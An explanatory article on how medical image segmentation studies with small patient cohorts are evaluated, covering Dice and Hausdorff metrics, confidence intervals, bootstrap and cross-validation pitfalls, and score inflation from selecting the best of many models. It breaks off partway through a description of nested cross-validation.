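# Medical image segmentation studies with small patient cohorts: how to evaluate them and report what they show

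## What does a segmentation study measure, and why are its cohorts small?

Medical image segmentation means marking the pixels in a medical image that belong to an organ, a lesion or some other structure. A CT or MRI scan is a three-dimensional stack of flat images, or slices, and its smallest units are blocks called voxels. Doctors have long outlined structures on such scans by hand, and neural networks can now draw many of these outlines. Researchers evaluate a network by comparing its outlines with an expert's on scans from patients whose scans were not used to build it. Many published evaluations include only about 10 to 60 such patients, frequently from a single hospital, and some authors still conclude that their model will work for patients in general.

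Radiotherapy planning is one of the main uses of segmentation. Before treatment, the patient has a CT scan, and an oncologist outlines the volume to irradiate and the nearby organs that radiation could harm. Planning software then calculates the dose each outlined structure will receive, so an outline that cuts off the edge of a tumour can leave that edge undertreated. Outlines are also used to calculate tumour volume, by multiplying the number of voxels inside the outline by the volume of one voxel.

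### From scan to score

The radiotherapy study *Comparison of Vendor-Pretrained and Custom-Trained Deep Learning Segmentation Models* has a typical design. The researchers gathered planning CT scans from 210 patients in four groups, 53 of them with head-and-neck cancer. The reference standard, meaning the expert outline against which a model's output is scored, was the contours that clinicians had already approved. They trained a head-and-neck model on 30 of the 53 patients, kept 5 for checks during development and tested it on the remaining 18.

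Software compares the two outlines of each structure in each test patient and produces one score per patient. The researchers average these scores and report the average in the abstract. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* that this average only estimates the quantity of interest, the mean over the whole population of such patients, which nobody can observe. Confidence intervals express how far off the estimate may be. The average can also hide large differences between patients. If nine patients score 0.90 and the tenth scores 0.40, the paper reports 0.85, which none of them scored.

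The reference standard is itself uncertain, because experts disagree about where a boundary runs. *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, a widely used reporting guideline, therefore advises against the common term "ground truth" (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024).

### The Dice score and the Hausdorff distance

Nearly every study reports the Dice score. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, found it in 95% of the segmentation papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image computing. Let A be the set of voxels inside the expert's outline and B the set inside the model's. The Dice score is then

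2|A∩B| / (|A| + |B|)

where the bars count voxels and A∩B is the overlap. It runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical outlines), and many papers give it in points out of 100. Suppose the expert marked 1,000 voxels, the model marked 900, and 800 lie in both sets. The score is 2 × 800 / (1,000 + 900), or 0.84. The model missed 200 voxels of the structure and added 100 that do not belong to it. Some papers report intersection over union instead, which divides the overlap by all the voxels that either party marked. Here that gives 800 / 1,100, or 0.73, for exactly the same outline.

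Neither measure gives credit for correctly labelled background, because most of a scan can be background and counting it would hide a model's errors. Müller, Soto-Rey and Kramer (2022), in *Towards a guideline for evaluation metrics in medical image segmentation*, note that CT and MRI scans regularly have 512 × 512 pixels per slice and hundreds of slices. With 200 slices, that is about 52 million voxels. A model that marked nothing would miss the 1,000-voxel structure and have a Dice score of 0, yet it would classify 99.998% of the voxels correctly. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) explains that comparing volumes alone also fails, because volume ignores location. A model that marked 1,000 voxels in the wrong part of the body would have exactly the right volume.

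The Dice score depends heavily on the size of the structure. If a model's outline of a cube-shaped lesion 10 voxels on a side falls one voxel short on every face, the model marks 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 of the lesion's 1,000 voxels and scores 0.68. With the same one-voxel error on a cube-shaped organ 100 voxels on a side, it marks 941,192 of a million voxels and scores 0.97. The scores differ because the outermost layer makes up almost half of the small cube and about 6% of the large one.

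A Dice score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which structure was segmented. Kocak, Klontzas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation metrics in medical imaging AI*, note that 0.7 might be excellent for a complex, variable structure and mediocre for a simple one. El Jurdi, Varoquaux and Colliot (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Performance Estimates in Brain MRI Segmentation*, applied the same software to two brain tasks, with 100 training patients for each. The mean score was 0.90 for the front part of the hippocampus and 0.80 for the swelling around brain tumours. The hippocampus scored higher despite being small, so size cannot be the whole explanation. Its position and shape are similar in everyone, whereas tumours vary in both.

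The Hausdorff distance compares boundaries rather than overlap. For every point on one outline, software measures the distance to the nearest point on the other, then does the same in the opposite direction. The Hausdorff distance is the largest of these distances. A variant, HD95, takes their 95th percentile so that a few stray voxels don't determine the result. Both are usually given in millimetres. They are 0 for a perfect match and have no upper limit. The Hausdorff distance is about 1.7 voxels for both cubes above, with the largest distances at the corners.

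Software packages calculate HD95 differently. Podobnik and Vrtovec (2024), in *Understanding implementation pitfalls of distance-based metrics for image segmentation*, examined 11 open-source tools. Some take the larger of the two directional percentiles, one averages them, and others pool the distances before taking a percentile. Even the plain Hausdorff distance differed between tools by more than 100 mm in the worst cases, on identical pairs of outlines. HD95 values from two papers are comparable only if both teams used the same implementation.

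### Training, tuning, testing and the word "validation"

A neural network can fit its training patients closely and still fail on new ones, so researchers divide their patients into three sets before they begin. They train the network on the training set, use the tuning set to make decisions such as which settings to keep and when to stop training, and use the test set only to measure the finished model. Tuning scores cannot replace test scores, because the researchers chose the version that did best on the tuning patients, and part of its advantage there will be luck.

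These sets can be very small. In *DWFAU-Net*, Memon, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) built a model to outline the coronary arteries, which supply the heart muscle, using CT scans from 16 patients. Eleven patients were for training, 2 for tuning and 3 for testing. They used the 2 tuning patients to choose the image contrast, when to stop training and the threshold at which a pixel counts as artery.

Many papers call the tuning set the "validation set", but a doctor who reads that a model "was validated" will assume it was tested. Tejani and colleagues discourage the word and recommend "internal testing" and "external testing", but "internal validation" and "external validation" remain common. Internal validation is evaluation on patients from the same source as the training data, and external validation is evaluation on patients from a source that had no part in development. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted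 delineation for postoperative radiotherapy in patients with lung cancer*, the researchers "independently validated and optimized" their model on what they call an external dataset of 149 patients. Patients used to optimise a model belong to the tuning set, wherever they come from. The study's actual test set was a later group of 55 patients enrolled at several centres.

External validation also varies in strength. The prostate cancer study *Evaluating the dosimetric impact of deep‐learning‐based auto‐segmentation in prostate cancer radiotherapy* added 8 patients from a separate radiotherapy centre to 20 internal test patients, so only those 8 provide evidence about other centres. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* reports that most external validation in brain tumour research uses a different public dataset, for example training on the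 2020 edition of a benchmark and testing on the 2021 edition. Tests on clinical data from several independent hospitals were rare.

When patients are scarce, researchers often use cross-validation. For example, they split the patients into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until every part has been used for testing. Memon and colleagues also did this, which gave them test results on all 16 patients instead of 3. But those results came from five different models, so their average describes the training procedure more than any one model that a hospital might install. André and colleagues and El Jurdi and colleagues both draw this distinction. Cross-validation within one hospital's data is also still internal validation, however many parts there are.

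### Why the patient is the unit

The 16 patients in the coronary study supplied 4,133 slices, 777 of them from the 3 test patients. The sample size is the number of patients, because neighbouring slices show the same arteries, with the same disease, from the same scanner. A model that mistakes a vein for an artery in one slice will probably do so in the next. Memon and colleagues call slices from one patient "highly correlated" and therefore base their conclusions on patients.

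The standard formula for clustered samples shows how much the correlation matters. If k patients contribute m slices each, and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two slices from the same patient, then the average over all slices is only as precise as an average over

km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent slices. With 16 patients, about 258 slices each and a correlation of 0.9, the 4,133 slices are worth about 18. If the correlation were only 0.5 they would be worth about 32. More slices per patient barely change either figure, whereas more patients raise it in proportion. For claims about patients in general, then, 16 patients with 4,000 slices are still 16 observations.

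Counting organs or lesions instead of patients can also make a cohort look larger than it is. Podobnik and Vrtovec obtained 1,559 pairs of outlines from 30 head-and-neck patients, because each patient had both a CT and an MRI scan, and two experts each outlined up to 30 organs on every scan. That is plenty for comparing software tools, which was their purpose, but the sample is still 30 patients. *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments*, a statistical paper on findings in medical images, resamples whole patients because a patient is "a 'random' factor, but a lesion within a patient is not". The data also need to be split by patient, because the score comes out too high if slices from one patient are in both the training and the test set.

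### How small the cohorts are, and why

El Jurdi and colleagues surveyed the 133 papers on 3D segmentation that three medical imaging journals published in 2022, which reported 300 experiments. The median test set had 25 cases, and the range was 1 to 1,543. Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 221 segmentation papers from MICCAI 2023. About three-quarters of the papers had a separate test set. The median size of these test sets was 62, and a quarter of them had a size of 25 or smaller.

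These two medians are not evidence of growth from one year to the next, because the journal survey covered only 3D segmentation, while the conference count covered all segmentation papers and counted images instead of patients. One patient may contribute several images, so the median number of patients at MICCAI could be well below 62. No later count covers the field as broadly. *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software* gives a narrower one, reviewing studies in which clinicians draw outlines and correct a computer's. Those studies used between 1 and 55 patients each.

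Cohorts are probably small mainly because expert outlines take so much work. A classification study needs only one label per image, but a segmentation study needs a trained person to mark the structure voxel by voxel, and El Jurdi and colleagues attribute the small test sets to this work. In coronary imaging, Pedersson, de Knegt and colleagues (2026), in *ImageCAS-X*, describe manual tracing as so laborious that cardiologists rely on semi-automated methods. In response, they published outlines for 800 scans, which shows that larger cohorts are possible where many scans are already public. Cohorts can also shrink after the outlines are finished. The collection behind the 16-patient study had 18 scans with expert contours, but two were dropped because they had no usable masks after file conversion.

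Cohorts can also be small because the disease is uncommon. Aortic dissection, an emergency in which the wall of the body's largest artery tears, is one example. *Performance of image-based deep learning models for aortic dissection segmentation and diagnosis* found 28 segmentation studies with a total of 1,810 patients, or about 65 per study for training and testing combined. Nineteen of the 28 studies used data from a single centre.

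Privacy law also makes large cohorts harder to assemble, though it is hard to say by how much. Scans are health records, so a research team generally needs ethics approval and must remove identifying details under rules such as HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in Europe. *A prospective development and evaluation of a 2D convolutional neural network-based auto-segmentation*, a cervical cancer study at one Indian centre, had ethics approval and used 190 de-identified datasets for organs and 90 for treatment targets. Each additional hospital would require another set of permissions, which may help explain why so many cohorts come from one place.

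### A small training set and a small test set

"Small sample size", often listed as a single limitation, covers two separate problems. A small training set may weaken the model. Memon and colleagues cite an earlier coronary model whose Dice score was 15.2% lower when its developers fine-tuned it on 18 labelled images instead of 500. A small test set makes the score less reliable without changing the model, which may be better or worse than the score suggests. A study can have one problem without the other, as the way several studies divided their patients shows.

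| Study | Structure or site | Training | Tuning | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memon and colleagues | Coronary arteries | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| *Comparison of Vendor-Pretrained and Custom-Trained Deep Learning Segmentation Models* | Left breast | 34 | 5 | 10 |
| *Artificial intelligence-assisted delineation for postoperative radiotherapy in patients with lung cancer* | Lung | 664 | 149 | 55 |
| El Jurdi and colleagues | Hippocampus | 100 | 50 | 110 |
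| El Jurdi and colleagues | Brain tumour | 100 | 50 | 334 |

The lung cancer model was trained on hundreds of patients, but its final test included only 55. El Jurdi and colleagues limited training to 100 patients and put most of the others in the test set, because they wanted to study the measurement and didn't need the best possible model.

When a team has 50 outlined patients, each one it puts in the test set is one fewer for training, and it will be tempted to favour training because a better model makes a better paper. Pretraining on other images or adding rotated and distorted copies of the scans can help when training data are scarce. These techniques do not add test patients, but they can free some by reducing the number needed for training. A hospital that evaluates a ready-made commercial model without retraining it can put all 50 into the test set.

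## How precisely can a few dozen patients measure accuracy?

The precision of an average score depends on the number of patients and on how much the scores vary between them. Anyone with the individual scores can calculate it in seconds, but few papers report it.

### Standard deviation, standard error and the 95% interval

The standard deviation, written σ, measures how far individual patients' scores typically lie from their average. The standard error measures how much that average would typically vary between groups of the same size. Testing more patients shrinks the standard error, but it does not shrink the standard deviation, because patients in a larger group still differ from one another just as much.

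The standard error follows from σ in a few steps. Each patient's score has variance σ². The variances of independent scores add up, so the sum of n scores has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The standard error is the square root of that:

σ / √n

An average of many independent scores roughly follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, even if the scores themselves do not. A normally distributed quantity falls within 1.96 standard errors of its centre 95% of the time, so the 95% confidence interval for the average is

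average ± 1.96 × σ / √n

Researchers don't know σ either and have to estimate it from the same patients. The t interval allows for this by using a multiplier larger than 1.96. The multiplier is 2.26 for 10 patients, 2.06 for 25 and 2.00 for 60.

The median test set in the journal survey by El Jurdi and colleagues has 25 patients. At that size, if σ is 2.8 Dice points, the standard error is 2.8 / 5 = 0.56 and the t interval is about ±1.2 points. If σ is 12 points, the standard error is 2.4 and the interval is about ±5. With the larger σ, a reported average of 80 is evidence that the true average is somewhere between 75 and 85, and a model could be mediocre at the low end of that range and good at the high end.

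The 95% describes the method, not any single interval. If many teams each tested the same model on their own 25 patients, about 95% of their intervals should contain the true average. The share that actually do is called the coverage. No team can tell whether its own interval misses the true average. The interval also doesn't describe the range of individual patients' scores. With σ at 12 and normally distributed scores, about two-thirds of patients would score outside the range from 75 to 85.

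### How many patients a given precision takes

The width w of the interval, from end to end, is 2 × 1.96 × σ / √n. Solving for n gives the test size for a target width:

n = (3.92 × σ / w)²

With σ = 2.8, an interval 1 point wide requires 121 patients, and an interval 4 points wide requires 8, or 11 with the t multiplier. With σ = 12, the same widths require 2,213 and 139 patients. El Jurdi and colleagues give similar guidance in round numbers. They estimate that a 1-point interval requires 100 to 200 patients when σ is around 3, and more than 1,000 when σ is around 15. They estimate that a 4-point interval requires about 200 patients when σ is around 15.

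The width of the confidence interval shrinks with the square root of the number of patients, so halving it takes four times as many patients. Doubling the test set from 25 to 50 patients doubles the experts' outlining work but narrows the interval by only 29%.

Planning is difficult because σ is unknown until the study is over. El Jurdi and colleagues suggest taking it from published studies of similar tasks, but it depends on the model as well as the organ. In an earlier study, *How Precise Are Performance Estimates for Typical Medical Image Segmentation Tasks?*, El Jurdi and Colliot (2022) trained a fairly basic network to outline the whole hippocampus and found an average Dice score of 80.7 with σ = 10.75. The later study used the same 260 scans and a stronger network, scored only the front part of the hippocampus, and found σ = 2.8. A planner who used the first figure would ask for about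 15 times as many patients as one who used the second.

A small pilot study is also an unreliable source for σ. El Jurdi and Colliot drew 100 random groups of 10 patients from their 110 test patients and calculated σ in each. The estimates averaged 8.2, well below the 10.75 in the full test set, probably because many groups included none of the few patients on whom the network did badly. The resulting intervals averaged 10.1 points wide, with a standard deviation of 5.9. Two teams with 10 patients each could easily report intervals 4 and 16 points wide for the same model.

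### The percentile bootstrap

The formula above relies on the average being roughly normal, which is doubtful for a small group with a few very low scores. The bootstrap avoids that assumption by resampling the scores themselves. Its simplest version, the percentile bootstrap, works as follows for 25 test patients:

1. List the 25 scores.
2. Draw 25 scores at random from the list, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some patients will come up more than once and others not at all. Any given patient is missing from about 36% of such draws.
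3. Average the 25 drawn scores and write the average down.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. El Jurdi and colleagues used 15,000 repetitions.
5. Sort the averages and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%, which here means 375 at each end. The range of the remaining averages is the 95% interval.

The 25 patients stand in for the whole population, and each draw stands in for a new test set. Nobody has to retrain the network or compare the outlines again, and the procedure took El Jurdi and colleagues about half a second on an ordinary laptop. They recommend the bootstrap over the formula because it needs fewer assumptions, though the two agreed closely in their data.

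### Two brain tasks at different test sizes

Those data came from the hippocampus and brain tumour tasks described earlier, for which the team used nnU-Net, a widely used system that configures itself for each dataset. The interval for the average Dice score was ±0.5 points for the hippocampus, with 110 test patients, and ±1.3 points for the tumours, with 334 test patients and σ = 11.9. The tumour score was less precise even though it came from three times as many test patients.

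El Jurdi and colleagues then asked what smaller studies would have found. For each test set size, they drew 100 random subsets of the test patients, calculated an interval for each subset and averaged the results.

| Test patients | Hippocampus, Dice points | Brain tumour, Dice points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±1.6 | ±6.6 |
| 20 | ±1.2 | ±4.9 |
| 30 | ±1.0 | ±4.2 |
| 50 | ±0.8 | ±3.2 |
| 100 | ±0.5 | ±2.2 |

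So 20 or 30 patients are enough to estimate the average to within about a point for an easy, regular structure. For tumours, the interval is still more than 4 points wide with 100 patients.

The bootstrap intervals were about as wide but slightly lopsided. With 10 tumour patients, they ran on average from 7.1 points below the mean to 5.9 points above it. They extended further below the mean because a few very low scores pulled some resampled averages down, and no score could be equally far above the mean.

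The Hausdorff distance was harder to measure precisely than the Dice score. With 10 tumour patients, the interval's width was 1.3 times the average for HD95 but only 0.16 times the average for the Dice score, so a paper that reports HD95 on 10 patients establishes little more than its order of magnitude.

### Do 95% intervals reach 95%?

El Jurdi and colleagues measured how wide the intervals were but not how often they contained the true average. André and colleagues tested this with the results of 19 models on 12 segmentation tasks from the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a public competition that also supplied the two brain datasets. The tasks included segmenting tumours and organs in the brain and abdomen, and the liver's blood vessels.

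Checking coverage requires knowing the true average, which can't be known from a sample of real patients. André and colleagues therefore smoothed the observed scores for each of the 228 pairs of model and task into a continuous distribution, which they treated as the whole population. They drew 10,000 artificial test sets from each population at each of nine sizes between 10 and 250, calculated an interval for each test set, and counted how many intervals contained the population average. These populations only approximate real ones, but the main findings held when the team changed the smoothing method.

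With 10 patients, 95% t intervals for the average Dice score contained the true average 92.5% of the time, compared with 88% to 89% for the bootstrap methods. The bootstrap intervals therefore missed it more than one time in 10, instead of the intended one in 20. Part of the gap arises because the percentile bootstrap ignores the uncertainty in σ and slightly understates the spread, which together make its intervals roughly 18% narrower than t intervals at this size. By 50 patients, the difference had almost disappeared.

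An interval with good coverage can still be too wide to be useful. Typically, an interval 0.1 wide on the Dice scale (10 points) required about 50 patients, and one 0.05 wide required about 250. By the formula, these figures imply a σ of about 18 to 20 points, larger than for either of the brain tasks above. With that σ, 25 patients would give an interval of around ±8 points. The tasks varied widely, though, and for a quarter of the pairs, fewer than 50 patients were enough for a width of 0.05.

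Distance metrics needed more patients before their intervals became reliable. In the typical case, coverage reached 92.5% with about 25 patients for the Dice score and about 75 for the average symmetric surface distance, the average gap between the two outlines' surfaces. André and colleagues attribute this to skewness. Distances have no upper limit, so a few patients can have very large values. Most small test sets contain none of these patients, so the average distance and its estimated spread both come out too low, and the interval is too narrow and centered too low. Differences in skewness accounted for about 48% of the variation in how quickly coverage approached 95%.

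The same problem can affect Dice scores. Intervals for the average Dice score had the worst coverage where a model had a few extreme scores. Intervals for the median had good coverage in those cases because the median is little affected by extreme scores, but the patients with those scores may be the ones a doctor most needs to hear about.

The default method in software can also be a poor one. SciPy, a popular Python library, offers three versions of the bootstrap and defaults to BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated), which adjusts the percentile interval for bias and skewness. BCa worked well for averages but failed badly for medians, where its coverage became worse as the test set grew. One of its corrections depends on how the result changes when each patient is left out in turn. An average changes a little with each omission, but a median can take at most three different values, so the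 correction is unreliable or even undefined for medians. The plain percentile bootstrap did not have this problem and was the most dependable method across all the settings, although the t interval is better for the average of 10 or 20 scores.

Some methods for computing confidence intervals guarantee at least 95% coverage for scores between 0 and 1, however skewed their distribution. The best known uses Hoeffding's inequality, but the guarantee makes its intervals very wide. With 25 patients, the interval extends 27 Dice points either side of the mean, regardless of their scores. In the study by André and colleagues, Hoeffding intervals were typically more than three times as wide as t intervals.

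### Why segmentation needs fewer patients than classification

Classification studies need much larger test sets for the same precision. El Jurdi and colleagues estimate that a classifier with an accuracy above 90% needs about 10,000 images for a confidence interval 1 point wide. André and colleagues, whose comparison included 12 classification tasks, found that an interval 0.1 wide took about 250 observations for classification and about 50 for segmentation.

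Both groups explain this by the amount of information in each image. A classifier is either right or wrong about an image, while a Dice score summarizes thousands of voxels and can take almost any value between 0 and 1. If a classifier is right with probability p, its scores are all 0 or 1 and their standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.30 for an accuracy of 90%. The formula for n gives about 13,800 images for a 1-point interval. This is the largest standard deviation possible for scores between 0 and 1 with the same average, because every score is at one end of the scale. Dice scores mostly cluster around their average, so their σ is smaller and fewer images are needed, since n is proportional to σ².

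The advantage depends on that clustering. If a model outlines the lesion well in most patients but misses it completely in the rest, its Dice scores are near 0.9 or exactly 0. This makes σ nearly as large as a classifier's, so the study needs nearly as many patients.

### How rarely papers report an interval

Of the 133 journal papers that El Jurdi and colleagues surveyed, only 11 gave a confidence interval or a standard error. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues found worse reporting in *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024), which reviewed the same 221 MICCAI 2023 conference papers as their later *False Promises* study. Only one paper gave confidence intervals, and 54.8% gave no measure of variability. About a fifth reported a standard deviation, but most of these didn't explain how they had calculated it. A reader who sees "80 ± 3" in such a paper can't know whether the 3 describes variation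 across patients, cross-validation folds or repeated training runs.

Christodoulou and colleagues then estimated the missing intervals, which required a σ for each paper. They noticed in the Decathlon results that σ follows the average Dice score fairly closely, and that models that score near 100 usually vary less. They fitted a curve to 189 pairs of average and σ, used it to estimate σ from each paper's reported average, and put that σ into the t interval. As a check, they applied the curve to 56 past MICCAI competitions where the real σ was available. For test sets of more than 20, the estimated and real interval widths differed by a median of 0.0024.

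Only 77 of the 221 papers supplied enough information to estimate a confidence interval. The median interval width was 0.03, or 3 Dice points. The middle half of the widths ranged from 0.02 to 0.06, and the largest was 0.31. The median gap between a paper's best and second-best methods was only 0.01, which casts doubt on many claims of superiority. The intervals may also be too narrow for papers that had several images per patient.

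### What the interval leaves out

A confidence interval covers only the error from testing a random sample of patients instead of all of them. It applies only to future patients from the same population, so it does not cover distribution shift, such as different scanners or sicker patients at another hospital.

An interval from a test set also applies to only one trained network. Training again with different patients, or just different random starting values, produces a different network whose true average may be higher or lower. El Jurdi and colleagues point out that an interval for the whole training procedure requires many training runs and is wider. The narrower interval in a paper therefore does not apply to a version that a hospital retrains on its own scans.

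Both the formula and the standard bootstrap also assume independent observations. Suppose a team treats two scans from each of 25 patients as 50 observations. If the two scores from one patient have a correlation of 0.9, the scans are equivalent to about 26 independent observations by the formula for clustered samples in the previous section, and the correct interval is nearly 1.4 times as wide as the calculated one. Averaging each patient's scores first, or resampling whole patients in the bootstrap, avoids the error.

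### Why cross-validation complicates the calculation

Many studies have no separate test set. El Jurdi and Colliot found that about a third of 107 segmentation experiments published in one leading journal in 2022 reported only cross-validation results. Five-fold cross-validation with 50 patients yields 50 test scores, but these scores are not independent, so putting n = 50 into the formula is not justified.

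Each of the five models trains on 40 patients and is tested on the other 10. If one model turns out badly, its 10 test patients all tend to score low. Scores from different folds are also connected, because any two models share 30 training patients and each patient tested in one fold helps train the other four models.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, show how these connections enter the variance of the average. With n patients in K folds, it is

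a₁/n + ((n/K − 1)/n) × a₂ + ((n − n/K)/n) × a₃

Here a₁ is the variance of a single score, a₂ is the covariance of two scores from the same fold, and a₃ is the covariance of two scores from different folds. The usual formula keeps only the first term. For 50 patients in five folds, the weights on a₁, a₂ and a₃ are 0.02, 0.18 and 0.80, so even small covariances matter. If every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.02, the variance of the mean score would almost double and the interval would need to be 1.4 times as wide.

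Bates and colleagues simulated datasets of 90 observations with 1,000 features each, trained a simple classifier and calculated 90% intervals from ten-fold cross-validation. The intervals missed the true error rate 31% of the time instead of the intended 10%, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach 10%. A team cannot measure the covariances and correct for them, because mathematicians have proved that a single run of cross-validation cannot provide an unbiased estimate of the variance. Bates and colleagues propose a nested form of cross-validation that came close to the intended coverage in many of their examples, but it requires far more training runs, which is a serious obstacle for 3D segmentation networks.

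A cruder shortcut is to average the scores within each fold and treat the five fold averages as the sample. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) tested this method on 2,047 tabular classification datasets and found that its nominal 95% intervals had an actual coverage of 55%. Dependence between the folds explains only part of the shortfall. With the multiplier 1.96, even five independent averages would give a coverage of only about 88%, because five values are too few to estimate the spread well. The 55% can't be carried over to segmentation, because none of the datasets contained images.

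El Jurdi and Colliot raise a more basic objection to this shortcut, that the number of folds is arbitrary. A team can repeat five-fold cross-validation 20 times with new random splits, obtain 100 fold averages and divide their standard deviation by √100. This makes the interval very narrow even though the team has added no patients.

The usual formula applied to individual patients' scores is easier to defend if the claim is modest enough. *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (2020) proves that intervals based on cross-validation can be accurate in large samples if the training procedure is stable, meaning that replacing one training observation barely changes the results. O'Connell and Speiser (2026) explain in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* that the resulting interval is valid for the average performance of the particular models trained in that run. As an interval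 for the performance of the training procedure in general, it omits the effect of which patients were available for training. The omitted part can be positive or negative, so the interval is not always too narrow, although Bates and colleagues expect the covariances to be positive as a rule. These guarantees are for large samples, and a neural network trained on 40 patients may not be stable.

O'Connell and Speiser also show that, to a first approximation, the number of folds makes no difference to the variance, and that under ordinary conditions leaving out one patient at a time gives the smallest variance. This contradicts the common textbook warning that using many folds increases the variance because the training sets overlap more. The practical argument against leaving out one patient at a time is that 50 patients would require 50 training runs.

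None of this makes cross-validation a bad way to estimate the average itself, because it tests every patient. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, measured the benefit of going further and repeating random splits many times. If v is the variance of the score from one split and c is the covariance between the scores from two splits, the average over s splits has variance

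v/s + ((s − 1)/s) × c

More splits shrink the first term towards zero, but c remains because every split reuses the same patients. In simulations with 1,000 training observations, 200 splits gave the precision of a single test set 5 to 15 times as large. On real data (small patches of pathology slides, and written reviews), 20 splits gave the precision of a test set up to about 11 times as large. Each test set held a fifth of the data, so testing every observation once would suggest a gain of about 5 times. Larger gains are possible because repeated training also averages out each model's individual errors. The gains were smaller with very few labelled observations, and Eve and colleagues did not test segmentation.

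Retraining a network several times on one fixed split, which is common in deep learning, helps less. It averages out the randomness of training, but the test patients stay the same, so the score is still too high if they happen to be easy cases. Repeating the whole cross-validation with new splits does not give a confidence interval either, because, as O'Connell and Speiser point out, the spread between repetitions reflects only how the patients were divided. Even if 20 repetitions on the same 50 patients all give averages between 79.5 and 80.5, another 50 patients could give 75.

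## Why do comparisons and selective reporting on small test sets exaggerate results?

Testing on few patients makes a score imprecise but does not by itself inflate it. If the test patients are a random sample, their average score falls below the true value about as often as above it, and the errors cancel out over many studies. Scores become inflated when researchers compare several and keep the best. With few patients, scores vary more by chance, so the best one tends to be further above its true value.

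Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021) measured this chance variation in a classification task in *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*. They trained a classifier to tell people with depression from healthy people by their brain scans, and it was right 61% of the time on a large test set. When they tested the same classifier on 1,000 random groups of 20 people, its accuracy ranged from 35% to 95% and was 70% or higher in 30% of the groups. With groups of 100 people, the range narrowed to between 51% and 79%. A team that happened to recruit one of the highest-scoring groups of 20 could therefore publish a much better result than other teams using the same classifier.

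### The best of ten equally good models

Suppose a team tests ten segmentation models on the same 15 patients and reports the one with the highest average Dice score. Each model's true average is 80, and scores vary across patients with a standard deviation of 12 points, so the standard error of each average is 12 / √15 = 3.1 points. The largest of ten independent values from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the models' errors are independent, the reported score will therefore be too high by an average of 1.54 × 3.1 = 4.8 points, or about 85 instead of 80.

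Independent errors are unlikely when the test patients are the same for every model, because a patient with a faint tumour boundary will lower all ten scores. If the per-patient scores of any two models have a correlation of ρ, a share ρ of the variance in each average is common to all the models. That part raises or lowers all ten together, so choosing among them cannot exploit it. The expected excess becomes

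1.54 × (σ / √n) × √(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.8, this is 2.1 points. The table gives the excess for other numbers of models and patients, again with σ = 12.

| Models tried | 15 patients, independent errors | 15 patients, ρ = 0.8 | 60 patients, independent errors | 60 patients, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 7.8 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 1.7 |

These figures assume that the models are equally good, that they all have the same σ, that every pair has the same correlation, and that the averages are roughly normal. They also assume that the team chooses by the average score alone. If one model is clearly better than the others, it will usually score highest for that reason, and its score will be less inflated. If a few patients have very low scores, the averages are skewed and the figures are only rough.

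Choosing the top model is still sensible, since it is at least as likely as any other to be the best. Reporting the score that led to its selection is a mistake, because its expected score on 15 new patients would be 80 again.

The top-ranked model also leads the runner-up partly by chance. Among ten equally good models, the highest mean score is expected to exceed the second highest by 0.54 standard errors. With 15 patients, that is 1.7 points if the models' errors are independent and 0.7 points if their correlation ρ is 0.8. The median lead in the MICCAI 2023 segmentation papers was 1 point.

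### Choosing on the test patients

A team can use the test set for development without training on it. For example, many teams save versions of a network at intervals during training. If they score every version on the test patients and report the best score, they have used the test set to choose when to stop training. The versions are similar, so their scores are highly correlated, but there may be many of them. With 100 versions, 15 patients and ρ = 0.95, the expected excess is still 1.7 points.

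A researcher may also make these choices over months, changing the method, repeating the cross-validation, and keeping each change that raises the score. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, call this "overfitting by observer". Even if each run separates training from test patients correctly, the test patients have become a tuning set because the researcher used their scores to decide which changes to keep.

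Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, shows how much such choices can affect accuracy when the labels are unpredictable. He took brain scans of a person looking at pictures of faces and places, and swapped the two labels in every other scanning session, so no method could be expected to predict them better than chance (50%). He ran almost 50 standard combinations of classifier, feature selection and image smoothing. With all 12 sessions, their cross-validated accuracies ranged from 44% to 52%. With 6 sessions the highest was 57%, and with 4 sessions it was 71%. Some of this variation may have come from changes in the person's attention between sessions. Still, a researcher who had only 4 sessions and reported only the best combination would have claimed accuracy well above chance.

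Competitions offer a check on real projects because they often have two test sets. On Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, teams see their scores on a public test set while they work and on a private test set only at the end. Varoquaux and Cheplygina compared the two sets of scores in eight medical imaging competitions, three of them on segmentation. In five of the eight, the chance variation between public and private scores was larger than the winner's lead over an entry at the edge of the top 10%.

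The segmentation results were mixed. In a competition to outline pneumothorax (air that has leaked around a lung), scores fell from the public to the private test set by more than the winner's lead. Teams may have fitted their methods to the public scores, although a difference between the patients in the two sets could also explain the drop. In a competition to outline nerves, the winner's lead was larger than the noise, so the winning method was probably better than the others.

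### What nested cross-validation repairs

Cross-validation gives an inflated score if a team uses the same test folds to choose settings and to report performance. Nested cross-validation separates the two tasks. With five parts, it works as follows:

1. Set one part of the patients aside.
2. Run an ordinary cross-validation within the other four parts for every candidate setting, and choose the setting with the best average.
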